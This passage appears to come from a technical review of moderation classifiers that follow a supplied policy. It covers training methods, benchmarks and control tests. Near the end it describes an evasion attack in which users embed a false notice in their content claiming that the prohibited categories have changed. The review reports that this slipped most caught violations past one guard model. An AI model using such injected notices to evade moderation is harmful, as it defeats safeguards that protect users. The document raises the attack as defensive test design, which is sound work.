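Errors also accumulate across queries. If a policy has ten prohibitions and the model wrongly answers "yes" to each query for 2% of acceptable texts, the operator will block about 18% of acceptable texts, assuming the errors are independent. Mistral's shortcut is to list the categories in the general instruction and ask only "Is this content unsafe?" But the word "unsafe" can lead the model to use its default idea of harm, as safety vocabulary did in the tests by Alloula and colleagues.

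DynaGuard can read a long list of rules in one pass, and the 8-billion-parameter version stayed above 50% accuracy even on policies with 91 rules. It struggled more with complicated rules than with long lists. It got 61% of the test examples with multi-clause rules wrong, and 53% of those that required counting. Its training labels may be part of the reason. GPT-4o judged each rule separately, and a dialogue counted as a violation if it broke any rule, so no rule in the training data could cancel or modify another.

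Even the best general models often fail when rules interact. In the SafePyramid benchmark, each policy has about 20 rules, and the model must list every rule that was violated. GPT-5.5, the top scorer, got the list exactly right in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked them.

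## Computing labels from rules and training on matched pairs

A language model that labels content under an edited policy can miss the edit, and the wrong label then goes into the training data. Song and colleagues avoid this by having models record what is in an image without seeing the policy. A short program then applies the policy to that record. In July 2026 the team used this method to train PolicyShiftGuard, an image classifier with a 3-billion-parameter version and a 7-billion-parameter version. Both start from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for text and images, and were trained on fewer than 7,000 examples.

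### From recorded facts to a label

The team divided image moderation into seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods such as drugs and alcohol, brands and copyright, cultural taboos, privacy, and text inside images. For each category they listed attributes, which are yes-or-no facts a viewer can check, such as whether the image contains a licence plate or a cannabis leaf. Some attributes count against an image, while others can excuse it, such as being a medical illustration.

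Three models answer 53 of these questions about every image, and the majority answer is kept. All three agreed on 97.5% of the 475,569 answers. Much of this agreement was easy to reach, because most questions have an obvious "no" for most images (a photo of a sofa contains no heroin, bank card or hate symbol). The other 2.5% averages 1.3 disagreements per image, and these are probably most common in the borderline images that the team prefers for training and testing.

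Each policy has a description in English and an executable rule. The classifier reads the description, and the rule computes the label. Write A(x, c) for the recorded attributes of image x in category c, and f for the rule of policy p in that category. Then

z(x, c, p) = f(A(x, c))

is 1 if the policy prohibits the image and 0 if it allows it. The classifier receives a bundle of seven policies, one for each category, and the image violates the bundle if at least one of them prohibits it:

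y(x, bundle) = z₁ OR z₂ OR … OR z₇

For an invented example, take a photo of a beef burger beside a glass of apple juice. The attributes for cultural taboos might come out like this:

| Attribute | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beef | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pork | No | No | No | No |
| Alcoholic drink | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tattoos | No | No | No | No |
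| Offensive gesture | No | No | No | No |
| Taboo act, such as shoes on a tatami mat | No | No | No | No |

Two of the team's real policies disagree about this photo:

| Policy | Executable rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halal/Kosher | Pork OR alcoholic drink | 0 OR 0 = allowed |
| India-friendly | Beef OR offensive gesture OR taboo act | 1 OR 0 OR 0 = violation |

If the other six policies in the bundle allow the photo, replacing the Halal/Kosher policy with the India-friendly one flips the label.

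If a second model had mistaken the juice for beer, the program would have returned "violation" under both policies, and the Halal/Kosher label would be wrong. A wrong attribute affects every label that depends on it. But the labelling models never see the rule against beef, so they can't disregard it because they think burgers are harmless. Human reviewers judged 95% of the finished test labels reasonable.

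People will disagree about whether an image is sexually suggestive, which is one of the team's attributes. Facts about an AI agent's actions are easier to establish because the actions leave a log. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, run an agent's tool calls in a working environment and use the recorded outcomes to help decide whether the calls complied with a policy.

### What the rules leave out

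A rule can use only recorded attributes. The marketplace policy in the earlier example depends on whether a blade is longer than 10 cm, but none of the 53 questions covers length. To support that clause, the team would have to write a new question and have the models answer it for every image. This is tedious but possible. It would not work for a clause like "no photos that make our shop look cheap", which depends on an overall impression.

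Within these limits, new policies take almost no work to create. The cultural taboos category has six attributes, so there are 63 possible lists of prohibited things, and a program could label every image under all of them in seconds. The team uses seven policies in this category and 42 in total. They chose policies a real platform might want, but a classifier meant to follow any policy could have been trained on many more.

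The executable rule can also differ from the description that the classifier reads. The description of the team's general social media policy prohibits exposed genitals except in art, sport or cultural customs, but also allows medical content. A careful reader could therefore defend either label for an anatomical diagram that shows genitals. The program returns "violation" because the executable rule makes no exception for medicine.

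The policy for gaming platforms has a clearer mismatch. Its description prohibits hate symbols "without fictional framing", but there is no attribute for fictional framing, so the rule checks for fictional graphic violence instead. The rule would label a screenshot of a swastika in a bloodless game set in Nazi Germany as a violation, even though the description allows it. In cases like these, training teaches the classifier to depart from the description.

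### Stage one: shuffled policies

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 examples with 16 policies. In two thirds of the examples, the image is close to a boundary between policies. The rest are clear violations and clearly allowed images, which keep the classifier reliable on ordinary content. The model outputs only "false" if the image is allowed, or "true" and the number of a violated category, as in "true | 05".

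A program shuffles the order of the seven policies and reassigns their names and numbers, then changes the number in the answer to match. Llama Guard and LPG used similar shuffling, and Feng and colleagues do the same in the training data for AdaGuard, their guard model for AI agents.

Shuffling never changes whether an image violates the bundle, so it removes only the shortcuts that depend on layout. The model could still memorise the 16 policies by their wording.

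### Stage two: matched pairs

For the second stage, the team wrote 14 more policies for venues such as a dating app, a museum archive and a vegan community. They then built 1,908 matched pairs (3,816 examples). In each pair, a policy in one bundle prohibits the image and the other bundle allows it.

Ordinary fine-tuning would treat the two examples in a pair separately. Song and colleagues add a loss that compares them. Let s⁺ be the model's score for the answer "unsafe" under the prohibiting policy, and s⁻ its score under the allowing policy. The pair loss is

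L_pair = max(0, m − (s⁺ − s⁻))

where m is the margin by which the first score should exceed the second. This type of formula is called a hinge loss, because it falls in a straight line as the gap grows and stays at zero once the gap reaches the margin. With a margin of 1:

| s⁺ (prohibiting policy) | s⁻ (allowing policy) | Gap | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 | 2.0 | −0.6 | 1.6 |
| 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.0 |
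| 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

A policy-blind classifier gives both examples the same score, so its loss is always the full margin.

Ordinary fine-tuning also penalises a policy-blind classifier on these pairs, but the pair loss plausibly helps because it moves the scores differently. Suppose the scores are log-odds, so that 0 means an even chance. Scores of 2.0 and 1.4 then give "unsafe" a probability of 88% under the prohibiting policy and 80% under the allowing one. The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, pushes each score in proportion to its error in probability, so it pushes the first up with a force of 0.12 and the second down with a force of 0.80. The model can therefore reduce this loss by lowering both scores, which makes it more lenient towards the image in general. The pair loss pushes the two scores apart with equal force, so the model can reduce it only by responding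 more strongly to the difference between the policies.

The pair loss would not be enough alone. Scores of 3.0 and 1.5 have a loss of zero, but the model would flag the image under both policies. The team therefore combines it with three other terms:

L = L_CE + λ₁ L_label + λ₂ L_pair + λ₃ L_cat

L_CE is the ordinary cross-entropy on the whole answer, L_label separates "true" from "false" within each example, and L_cat helps the model name the right category. The λs weight the terms, and moderate changes to them made little difference to the results. This second stage took less than an hour on four Nvidia A100 chips.

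### The Policy Shift Score

The team's test, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 examples built from 265 images, none of which appear in training. Each image appears with about 7.5 policy bundles on average. Half of the examples use policies that the classifier saw in stage one, and the other half use 12 held-out policies.

The Policy Shift Score measures whether a classifier changes its verdict when it should. For each group of examples that share an image and category, a program lists every pair with different correct answers. The classifier gets credit for a pair only if it answers both examples correctly. Its score for a group is the share of pairs it gets credit for, and the final score is the average over all groups.

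Suppose 2 policies prohibit an image and 3 allow it. There are 2 × 3 = 6 opposing pairs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Correct pairs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One error, on an allowing policy | 80% | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| One error, on a prohibiting policy | 80% | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Always blocks | 40% | 0 of 6 | 0% |
| Always allows | 60% | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The score for a group is the accuracy on its prohibiting policies multiplied by the accuracy on its allowing policies. In the first row, that is 2/2 × 2/3. An error lowers the score more on whichever side has fewer policies.

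The multiplication also gives a useful reference point. A classifier that tossed a coin for every example would be right half the time on each side, for an expected score of 25%. Many real models do worse, because they give an image the same verdict whatever the policy:

| Model | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.27 s |
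| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.1 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 6.0 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 66.7 | 64.8 | 0.13 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |

PolicyShiftGuard-3B has a lower F1 than Gemini 3 Flash Preview but a much higher Policy Shift Score. It had trained on 16 of the 28 tested policies, though, and Gemini had not.

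### What each ingredient contributed

Unlike the teams behind CoPE and SingGuard, Song and colleagues ran ablations on the parts of their method that are meant to teach policy-following. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average F1 | Policy Shift Score, familiar policies | Policy Shift Score, held-out policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stage one without shuffling | 65.7 | – | 67.2 |
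| Stage one | 72.9 | 83.1 | 57.5 |
| Stage one, then matched pairs without the pair loss | 59.2 | – | – |
| Stage one, then matched pairs with the pair loss | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

The model's F1 fell from 72.9 to 59.2 when it trained on matched pairs without the pair loss. This supports Song and colleagues' conclusion that more data alone does not explain the benefit of the second stage. The smaller model followed the same pattern, with an F1 of 65.8 after stage one, 56.1 without the pair loss and 66.7 with it.

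But it is odd that more than 3,000 correctly labelled examples, each paired with one that has the opposite label, made a classifier so much worse. Such pairs should be ideal for training a classifier not to use the shortcut. The model may have become too lenient or too strict overall, which the pair loss would help to prevent. The team evaluated each finished model more than once but reports no repeated training runs, so the result could also be due to an unlucky run.

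The second stage raised the 7B model's score on held-out policies by 13 points but lowered its score on familiar ones by 9, so the average of the two rose by less than 2 points. For an operator whose policies resemble the 16 from stage one, the model was better at switching before the second stage. The 3B model gained only 0.9 points of F1 from the second stage, and its score on held-out policies fell from 52.2 to 50.5.

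Shuffling raised the 7B model's average F1 by 7 points but lowered its Policy Shift Score on held-out policies by nearly 10. As a result, the complete method beats plain fine-tuning without shuffling by only 3 points on that score. The team did not test the pair loss without shuffling, and that combination might have scored higher still.

A difference of 3 points may well be chance, since the held-out half of the test has only 152 images. The differences of 10 and 13 points are less likely to be chance, but one training run per version is weak evidence even for those.

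### Short answers and written reasoning

The team also trained versions that write out their reasoning before they answer, and these did worse. After stage one, the 7B model had an average F1 of 72.9 with short answers and 64.0 with reasoning. Its Policy Shift Score on familiar policies was 83.1 with short answers and 60.3 with reasoning. The 3B model's F1 was 4 points lower with reasoning.

The gap for the 7B model was even wider after the second stage, at 76.9 to 64.6, but by then the two versions differed in training method as well as answer format. The model with short answers trained with the pair loss, while the reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded each answer separately without comparing two policies. The comparison after stage one is fairer because both versions learned from 3,000 examples with the same images, policies and labels.

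Other results point the opposite way:

| Model and measure | Short answers | Written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B after stage one, average F1 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| SingGuard, accuracy under changed policies | 72.0 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, untrained, Policy Shift Score | 4.4 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained, Policy Shift Score | 18.6 | 29.8 |

*SingGuard* compares two ways of using the same trained model, while Song and colleagues compare two models with different training. SingGuard's short answers may also benefit from its training on written reasoning, so we don't know how it would have scored if it had trained on short answers alone. SingGuard's comparison also favours its slow mode, because the reinforcement learning update excluded the opening verdict.

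The reasoning in the training data was also very different. For SingGuard, a teacher model checked the content against one rule at a time and gave evidence for each. Song and colleagues used 3,000 rationales of about three sentences each, covering the image, the policy and the decision. The language model that wrote them had the correct answer and instructions not to change it. A rationale written to fit a known answer shows what a justification looks like, but it may leave out the steps that would lead someone to the answer. When the classifier has to write such a rationale for a new image, a wrong first sentence can commit it to the wrong verdict. LPG's training data had the same weakness.

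Another possible cause is that long explanations dilute the training signal. If a rationale has 60 tokens and the verdict has 5, ordinary fine-tuning gives the verdict only 8% of the weight. SingGuard's team sets separate weights for the verdict, the reasoning and the violated rule. Feng and colleagues train AdaGuard to write an analysis and then list the violated rules. In reinforcement learning, they give the verdict two thirds of the weight, however long the analysis is.

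Reasoning helped the untrained Qwen3.5 models, as it helped Qwen3-4B in the clause-deletion test by Li and colleagues. A model that hasn't been trained on the task seems to need written reasoning steps to apply the policy to the content. Fine-tuning on short answers can apparently teach a model to do this without those steps, at least when the policy is as simple as a list of prohibited attributes with a few exceptions. Reasoning is probably more useful when clauses depend on one another, but neither experiment tests that separately.

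*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) ran a cleaner comparison on ordinary harm classification, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on the same 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning, three times each. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When a reasoning model wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found a figure of 2.5% for text with another guard model. Both papers suggest that such models reach a verdict first and then justify it.

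A stable verdict does not prove that the model decides before it reasons, since sound reasoning should also reach the same verdict each time. As further evidence, Na reports that a simple classifier could predict the verdict from the model's internal state near the start of its reasoning. More importantly for policy-conditioned classifiers, Na's models had learned one fixed notion of harm and received no policy, so their reasoning had no clauses to check. Na also says that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help.

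In practice, whether to write out reasoning may depend on speed. Doing so gained SingGuard 2.2 points but took 7.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.4 seconds for a short answer. Its hybrid mode, which writes out reasoning only when confidence in the first verdict is low, kept most of the gain (73.8%) and took 0.7 seconds.

### Results on held-out policies

PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right 86.3% of the time on familiar policies and 69.9% on held-out ones. The 3B model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 61.1%. The held-out half of the test is not harder in itself, since human accuracy was 88% on the familiar half and 90% on the held-out half, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview improved from 70.1% to 78.3%. The drop therefore comes mainly from the classifiers' lack of training on these policies.

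On the held-out policies, Gemini was more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard-7B (78.3% to 69.9%) but had a lower Policy Shift Score (55.9 to 70.4). One policy explains most of this discrepancy. It belongs to an identity-verification service and prohibits every image that does not contain an identity document or bank card, so a passport is allowed but a selfie or a landscape is a violation. All four privacy policies in the training data prohibit identity documents, so this policy reverses what PolicyShiftGuard had learned.

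PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 15.3% of the 150 privacy examples right, and Gemini got 92.0%. Excluding these examples, PolicyShiftGuard-7B was more accurate than Gemini, at about 80% to 76%. The failure hardly affects the Policy Shift Score, because the score requires examples with opposite answers and nearly all 150 privacy examples appear to be violations. (Qwen3.5-2B, which flagged almost nothing in this half of the test, got none of them right.) All 150 come from the only held-out privacy policy. A classifier can therefore have the best Policy Shift Score and still misapply one policy most of the time, so readers need to see the accuracy for each policy as well as the score.

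The results on regulated goods may have a similar cause. All four training policies in that category prohibit cannabis, and both held-out policies allow at least its display. The correct answer for the held-out examples was nearly always "allowed", but PolicyShiftGuard-7B got 27% of them wrong.

The results for cultural taboos are more encouraging. The training policies either prohibit both beef and pork or allow both. The held-out policies prohibit one and allow the other, as in the burger example, so a classifier that had only learned a general rule about meat would fail. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on 80.8% of the held-out examples in this category, compared with 45.5% for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 83.1% for Gemini. Some of these examples concern tattoos, alcohol or gestures, but the result suggests that the classifier can draw a distinction that none of its training policies made.

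According to its model card, PolicyShiftGuard may fail under policies that the benchmark does not represent. The same team wrote the training policies and all the held-out ones, using the same format, attributes and seven categories. Even the reversed privacy policy concerns identity documents, which the classifier had learned to recognise.

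## Testing on policies unlike those used in training

PolicyShiftGuard-7B correctly classified 81% of the test examples on cultural taboos, but only 15% of those on privacy. Neither set of policies was used in training, so to interpret results on held-out policies, we also need to know how much those policies differ from the training policies.

### Five degrees of novelty

Suppose a classifier has trained on policies for online forums, and one of them reads "Prohibited: insults to other members; adverts for alcohol." A new policy can differ from it to five degrees:

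| Degree | Invented test policy | How a classifier might cope without reading closely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wording | "Members must not demean one another or promote alcoholic drinks." | Apply the old policy from memory |
| New combination of known clauses | "Prohibited: insults to other members; adverts for tobacco." (The tobacco clause comes from another training policy.) | Recognise each clause and recall what it covered |
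| New boundary in a known harm area | "Prohibited: insults to other members, unless they insulted the writer first." | Flag all insults, which is right for most posts |
| New subject | "Prohibited: revealing the ending of a film released in the past month." | Flag any post about a recent film |
| Contradiction of common judgement | "Prohibited: thanking another member. Allowed: insults." | It can't, because its idea of harm gives the wrong answers |

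The degrees can overlap, and a later one is not always harder. Most of the models that Alloula and colleagues tested had no trouble with a ban on ball sports, a new subject on which they had no conflicting training. A small change to the definition of hate speech can be harder, because the classifier has already learned to apply a different definition.

### Training under one policy

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* measures how training under one policy affects performance under others. Piao and colleagues built the SafeEditBench test from about 120 images. Half are unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set, and half are copies in which an image editor removed the unsafe detail, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies, from L1 (the most permissive) to L5 (the strictest).

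According to the supplement to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Google's Gemini wrote the policies, with randomised categories and definitions. Several contradict common judgement. For example, policy L5 prohibits pictures of people kissing, and policy L1 allows hateful or shocking images unless they threaten, target or defraud someone. None of the images violates L1, and 59% violate L5.

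The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B under one policy at a time and tested it under all five. The scores are F1 in per cent, except under L1, where the score is simply the share of images that the model allowed:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
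| Supervised fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The collapse after fine-tuning on L1 is large but not very informative, because the correct answer under L1 was always "allowed" and the model learned to give that answer every time. Fine-tuning on L4 is a better example of the damage. It raised the score under L4 by 3 points but lowered the score under L5 by 12. Fine-tuning on L5 raised the score under L5 by 14 points and slightly improved the scores under L3 and L4, but scores fell by 7 points under L1 and 1 point under L2. The team describes these losses as severe, which seems too strong.

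Reinforcement learning caused smaller losses, partly because it changed the model less. It gained less than 3 points on L5, compared with 14 for fine-tuning. On L4, though, it did better than fine-tuning under both the trained policy and the stricter one.

As a baseline for the L5 scores, a program that flags every image would get an F1 of 74, because 59% of the images are violations. Only the model fine-tuned on L5 scored higher.

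### SafeGuard-VL

The team's classifier, SafeGuard-VL, learns in two stages. The first stage teaches it to describe about 100,000 unsafe images without judging them. Qwen2.5-VL writes each caption but tends to leave out disturbing details, so a second model adds them while changing as little else as possible. In the second stage, reinforcement learning on LlavaGuard's training images rewards SafeGuard-VL for correct verdicts under a supplied policy.

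To compare training methods, the team also ran the second stage alone on the data behind QwenGuard-7B, a classifier made by supervised fine-tuning:

| Model | LlavaGuard's own test | SafeEditBench | General image questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 57.1 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL, second stage only | 71.8 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

QwenGuard-7B did best on the test that matches its training and worst on everything else. It answered multiple-choice questions about traffic with a safety report. SafeGuard-VL, which was trained with reinforcement learning, kept its general abilities but still scored 3 points below the untrained model on SafeEditBench. Its training avoided most of the damage seen in QwenGuard-7B but did not teach it to follow new policies.

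Training on edited image pairs raised the untrained model's SafeEditBench score by less than a point, to 49.4. The edits change the image and keep the policy, the reverse of a matched pair. A classifier that ignores the policy can label both images correctly, so these pairs mostly teach it to detect finer details in the image.

Song and colleagues report that PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained from the same base model on 30 policies, scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, 13 points above the untrained model. This is some of the best evidence that training on varied policies helps a classifier follow policies written by other people, because PolicyShiftGuard's developers supplied neither the benchmark's images nor its policies. But the two classifiers also differ in their training images and loss functions, and we can't tell from an average over five policies whether the gain came from the odd policies or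 the conventional ones.

Training on more policies from one benchmark doesn't always help much on others. *UniGuard* (2026) added policies from the training half of PolicyGuardBench, a test for web agents, to a small guard model's training data. The model's score on the other half rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but its scores on DynaBench and a third benchmark barely improved.

### Real rules without a supplied policy

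For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from more than 150 official documents, including company codes of conduct, bar association guidance and the EU AI Act. The documents cover eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, programming, cybersecurity and general regulation. For each rule, language models with weak safety training wrote content that violates it. The researchers then prompted a model to make small edits that turned each violation into an acceptable text on the same subject.

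The team ran 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples. These are F1 scores for six of them, in per cent, with one subdomain shown for social media, human resources and regulation:

| Guardrail | Messaging apps | EU AI Act | HR, service firms | Finance | Law | Education | Code | Cyber |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71 | 68 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 80 | 64 | 85 |
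| WildGuard | 76 | 57 | 77 | 87 | 76 | 69 | 55 | 80 |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o) | 77 | 51 | 71 | 86 | 71 | 63 | 49 | 84 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 62 | 5 | 36 | 59 | 57 | 34 | 39 | 84 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39 | 12 | 31 | 2 | 3 | 18 | 25 | 51 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Half of the examples are violations, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67. Llama Guard 4 beat that only on cybersecurity. Most guardrails missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable text. On social media, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%. Scores also varied within a domain. Under Instagram's rules, the average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for identity misrepresentation.

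Kang and colleagues kept every guardrail in its default configuration, so their test measures how well the guardrails' built-in ideas of harm cover real rules. It can't measure how well they follow a written policy, however familiar or new. The most useful result here is Granite Guardian's F1 of 90 on finance, which it achieved without the finance rules. The violating texts ask for help with fraud or money laundering, and a general sense of misuse is enough to recognise them. If a policy-conditioned classifier had scored 90 on the same examples, that would not have shown that it used the policy. A test based on real policies therefore also needs content on which those policies disagree.

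### Bluesky's policy on Bluesky's posts

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test, run by academic researchers with no classifier of their own. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random, and gave classifiers a policy of about 3,000 words. The policy combined Bluesky's label definitions and community guidelines with detailed rules from the company that supplies its automated moderation. Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use. The policy mostly covers familiar harms, so the study tests whether classifiers can apply new boundaries in known areas.

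On the random posts, of which human annotators judged 2.7% to be violations, the team compared two safety models with the general-purpose models they are based on:

| Model | Policy | Posts flagged | Violations caught | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 42% | 0.14 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 50% | 0.24 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 83% | 0.44 |
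| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 96% | 0.13 |
| Mistral's base model | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 88% | 0.35 |

Llama Guard 4 improved with Bluesky's policy but stayed far behind Llama 4 Scout. Shieldstral flagged a third of ordinary posts, which is more surprising because Mistral built it to accept any policy. Mistral's own tests might not have revealed this. If half of the posts had been violations, the same error rates would have produced an F1 of about 0.84, close to the average of 0.85 that *Shieldstral* reports on text safety benchmarks.

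The format may explain part of the failure, since Mistral advises users to ask about one policy per query and Bluesky's policy has nine labels with many exceptions. A higher threshold might also have helped. In a commercial-style comparison under a 14-category policy, *Iris Content Guard* (2026) reduces the format problem by following each safeguard model's own instructions for placing the policy.

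General-purpose models did better. Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. This suggests that the models used the exceptions, although Majumdar and colleagues did not check whether irrelevant text of the same length would also make them flag fewer posts. The random sample contains only about 27 violations, so small differences in F1 mean little, but the difference between flagging 10% and 34% of posts is too large to be chance.

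### Policies with invented concepts

The hardest level of the SafePyramid benchmark uses concepts that no model can have met before. This level rewrites the policies with exceptions and conditions around a fictional framework with its own terms and definitions. Safety models that can only answer yes or no, such as DynaGuard, judge one rule at a time, and a program assembles the list of violated rules. *SafePyramid* gives these shares of exactly correct lists:

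| Model | How it sees the policy | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional framework |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

When gpt-oss-safeguard was given one rule at a time, with the related rules already sorted out, its difficulty with exceptions almost disappeared. This helped much less with the fictional framework. Combining many rules and learning new concepts are therefore separate problems.

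Requiring an exact list makes the decline look steeper than it is, because one error makes the whole list wrong and the policies get longer at each level. If a model judges each of n rules correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole list right with probability pⁿ. With averages of 29 and 33 rules per policy, gpt-oss-safeguard's scores when judging one rule at a time imply that its error rate per rule still more than doubled, from about 3% to about 7%. Part of the increase could come from the change of author, since Gemini wrote the policies with exceptions and Claude wrote the fictional ones.

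This benchmark also helps answer the earlier question of when written reasoning is useful. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting hardly helped with independent rules. On a score that tolerates some errors, the model gained 5.5 points with exceptions and conditions and 14.5 with the fictional framework.

### Controls

Control tests change the policy in a way that should have a known effect, and then check whether the verdicts change accordingly:

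| Control | Change | A classifier that follows the policy | A classifier that ignores it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal | Replace the policy with "Nothing is prohibited" | Allows everything | Keeps its verdicts |
| Swap | Supply a different policy in the same format | Gives the new policy's answers | Keeps its verdicts |
| Inversion | Exchange what is prohibited and what is allowed | Reverses every verdict | Keeps its verdicts, so 90% accuracy becomes 10% |
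| Rewording | Paraphrase every clause | Keeps its verdicts | Keeps its verdicts |

No single control is enough. A classifier that ignores the policy will always score perfectly when the policy is reworded. The test that removes the whole policy is too easy, since DynaGuard-8B passed it but usually missed the deletion of a single clause. That test should also put a statement that nothing is prohibited in the policy's place, because a blank policy has no clearly correct answer.

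Inversion is a hard test because a policy like "Prohibited: everything except threats" is strange, so a failure could be mere confusion. Repeating the test with neutral names for the two answers, such as the "class 1" and "class 2" that Alloula and colleagues used, helps to separate confusion from a learned idea of harm. Rewording the policy gives a baseline for the other tests. If paraphrases alone change 8% of verdicts, a swap that changes 10% has had almost no effect beyond that of rewording.

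In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested models that sort political texts into categories. They kept the category names but swapped the definitions, so "rally" might come with the definition of a march. They tried ten arrangements of the definitions on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets. On news reports of American protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definition 10.8% of the time and the original meaning of the name 55.8% of the time. With eight categories, random guessing would have matched the new definition 12.5% of the time.

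The team then fine-tuned two models on each dataset's normal labels. Agreement with the original meanings rose by 5 to 29 points in all six cases. Agreement with the swapped definitions fell in two cases, did not clearly change in three and rose by 2 points in one. Fine-tuning made the models more accurate on the normal task but generally no better at following its definitions. Training a classifier under one policy carries the same risk. However, the swap requires a model to misuse ordinary words, which is harder than applying a new boundary. A similar test for a content classifier would put the heading "No Hate Speech" above a rule on gambling adverts.

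*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reports an apparently conflicting result, that accuracy dropped significantly when the definitions were swapped or corrupted. The drop shows only that the definitions had some effect. On one dataset that Mishra and colleagues used, about political violence in Pakistan, 65% of Mistral-7B's answers matched neither the old nor the new definition. A swap test should therefore count answers that are correct under the new policy, as well as answers that are no longer correct under the old one.

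*Codebook LLMs* (2024) proposes a neat test for exceptions, which crosses a change to the policy with a change to the text. For an invented version, take a post that violates a ban on insults, and an added exception for posts that mention a lighthouse:

| | Policy without the exception | Policy with the exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post without "lighthouse" | Violation | Violation |
| Post with "lighthouse" | Violation | Allowed |

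A classifier fails in the top right if it becomes lenient whenever a policy has an exception, and in the bottom left if the odd word confuses it.

Users can also hide a false policy inside their content. Kang and colleagues included attacks that used a false notice that the list of prohibited categories had changed. Together with other attacks, these got 93% of previously caught violations past the larger Granite Guardian model and 20% past WildGuard. Classifiers trained to respond to changes in policy may be especially vulnerable to this trick, so a test should include it and count a changed verdict as an error.

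### Why the number of policies matters most

A test with thousands of examples can still be a small test. If a classifier misreads a clause, it will probably get many examples under that policy wrong, so another 100 examples mostly repeat what the first 100 revealed. Statisticians measure this similarity with the within-policy correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results under the same policy are no more alike than results under different ones, and 1 if they are all the same. For n examples spread evenly over the policies, with m examples each, the effective sample size is

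n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Take an invented test with 1,000 examples over 12 policies and a correlation of 0.1. Each policy has about 83 examples, so the effective size is 1,000 / (1 + 82.3 × 0.1), or about 108. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 108) = 0.086

or about 9 points. Treating all 1,000 examples as independent would give a margin of 3 points. More examples under the same policies hardly help:

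| Policies | Examples | Effective size | Margin at 70% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 1,000 | 108 | 8.6 points |
| 12 | 10,000 | 119 | 8.2 points |
| 50 | 1,000 | 345 | 4.8 points |
| 200 | 1,000 | 714 | 3.4 points |

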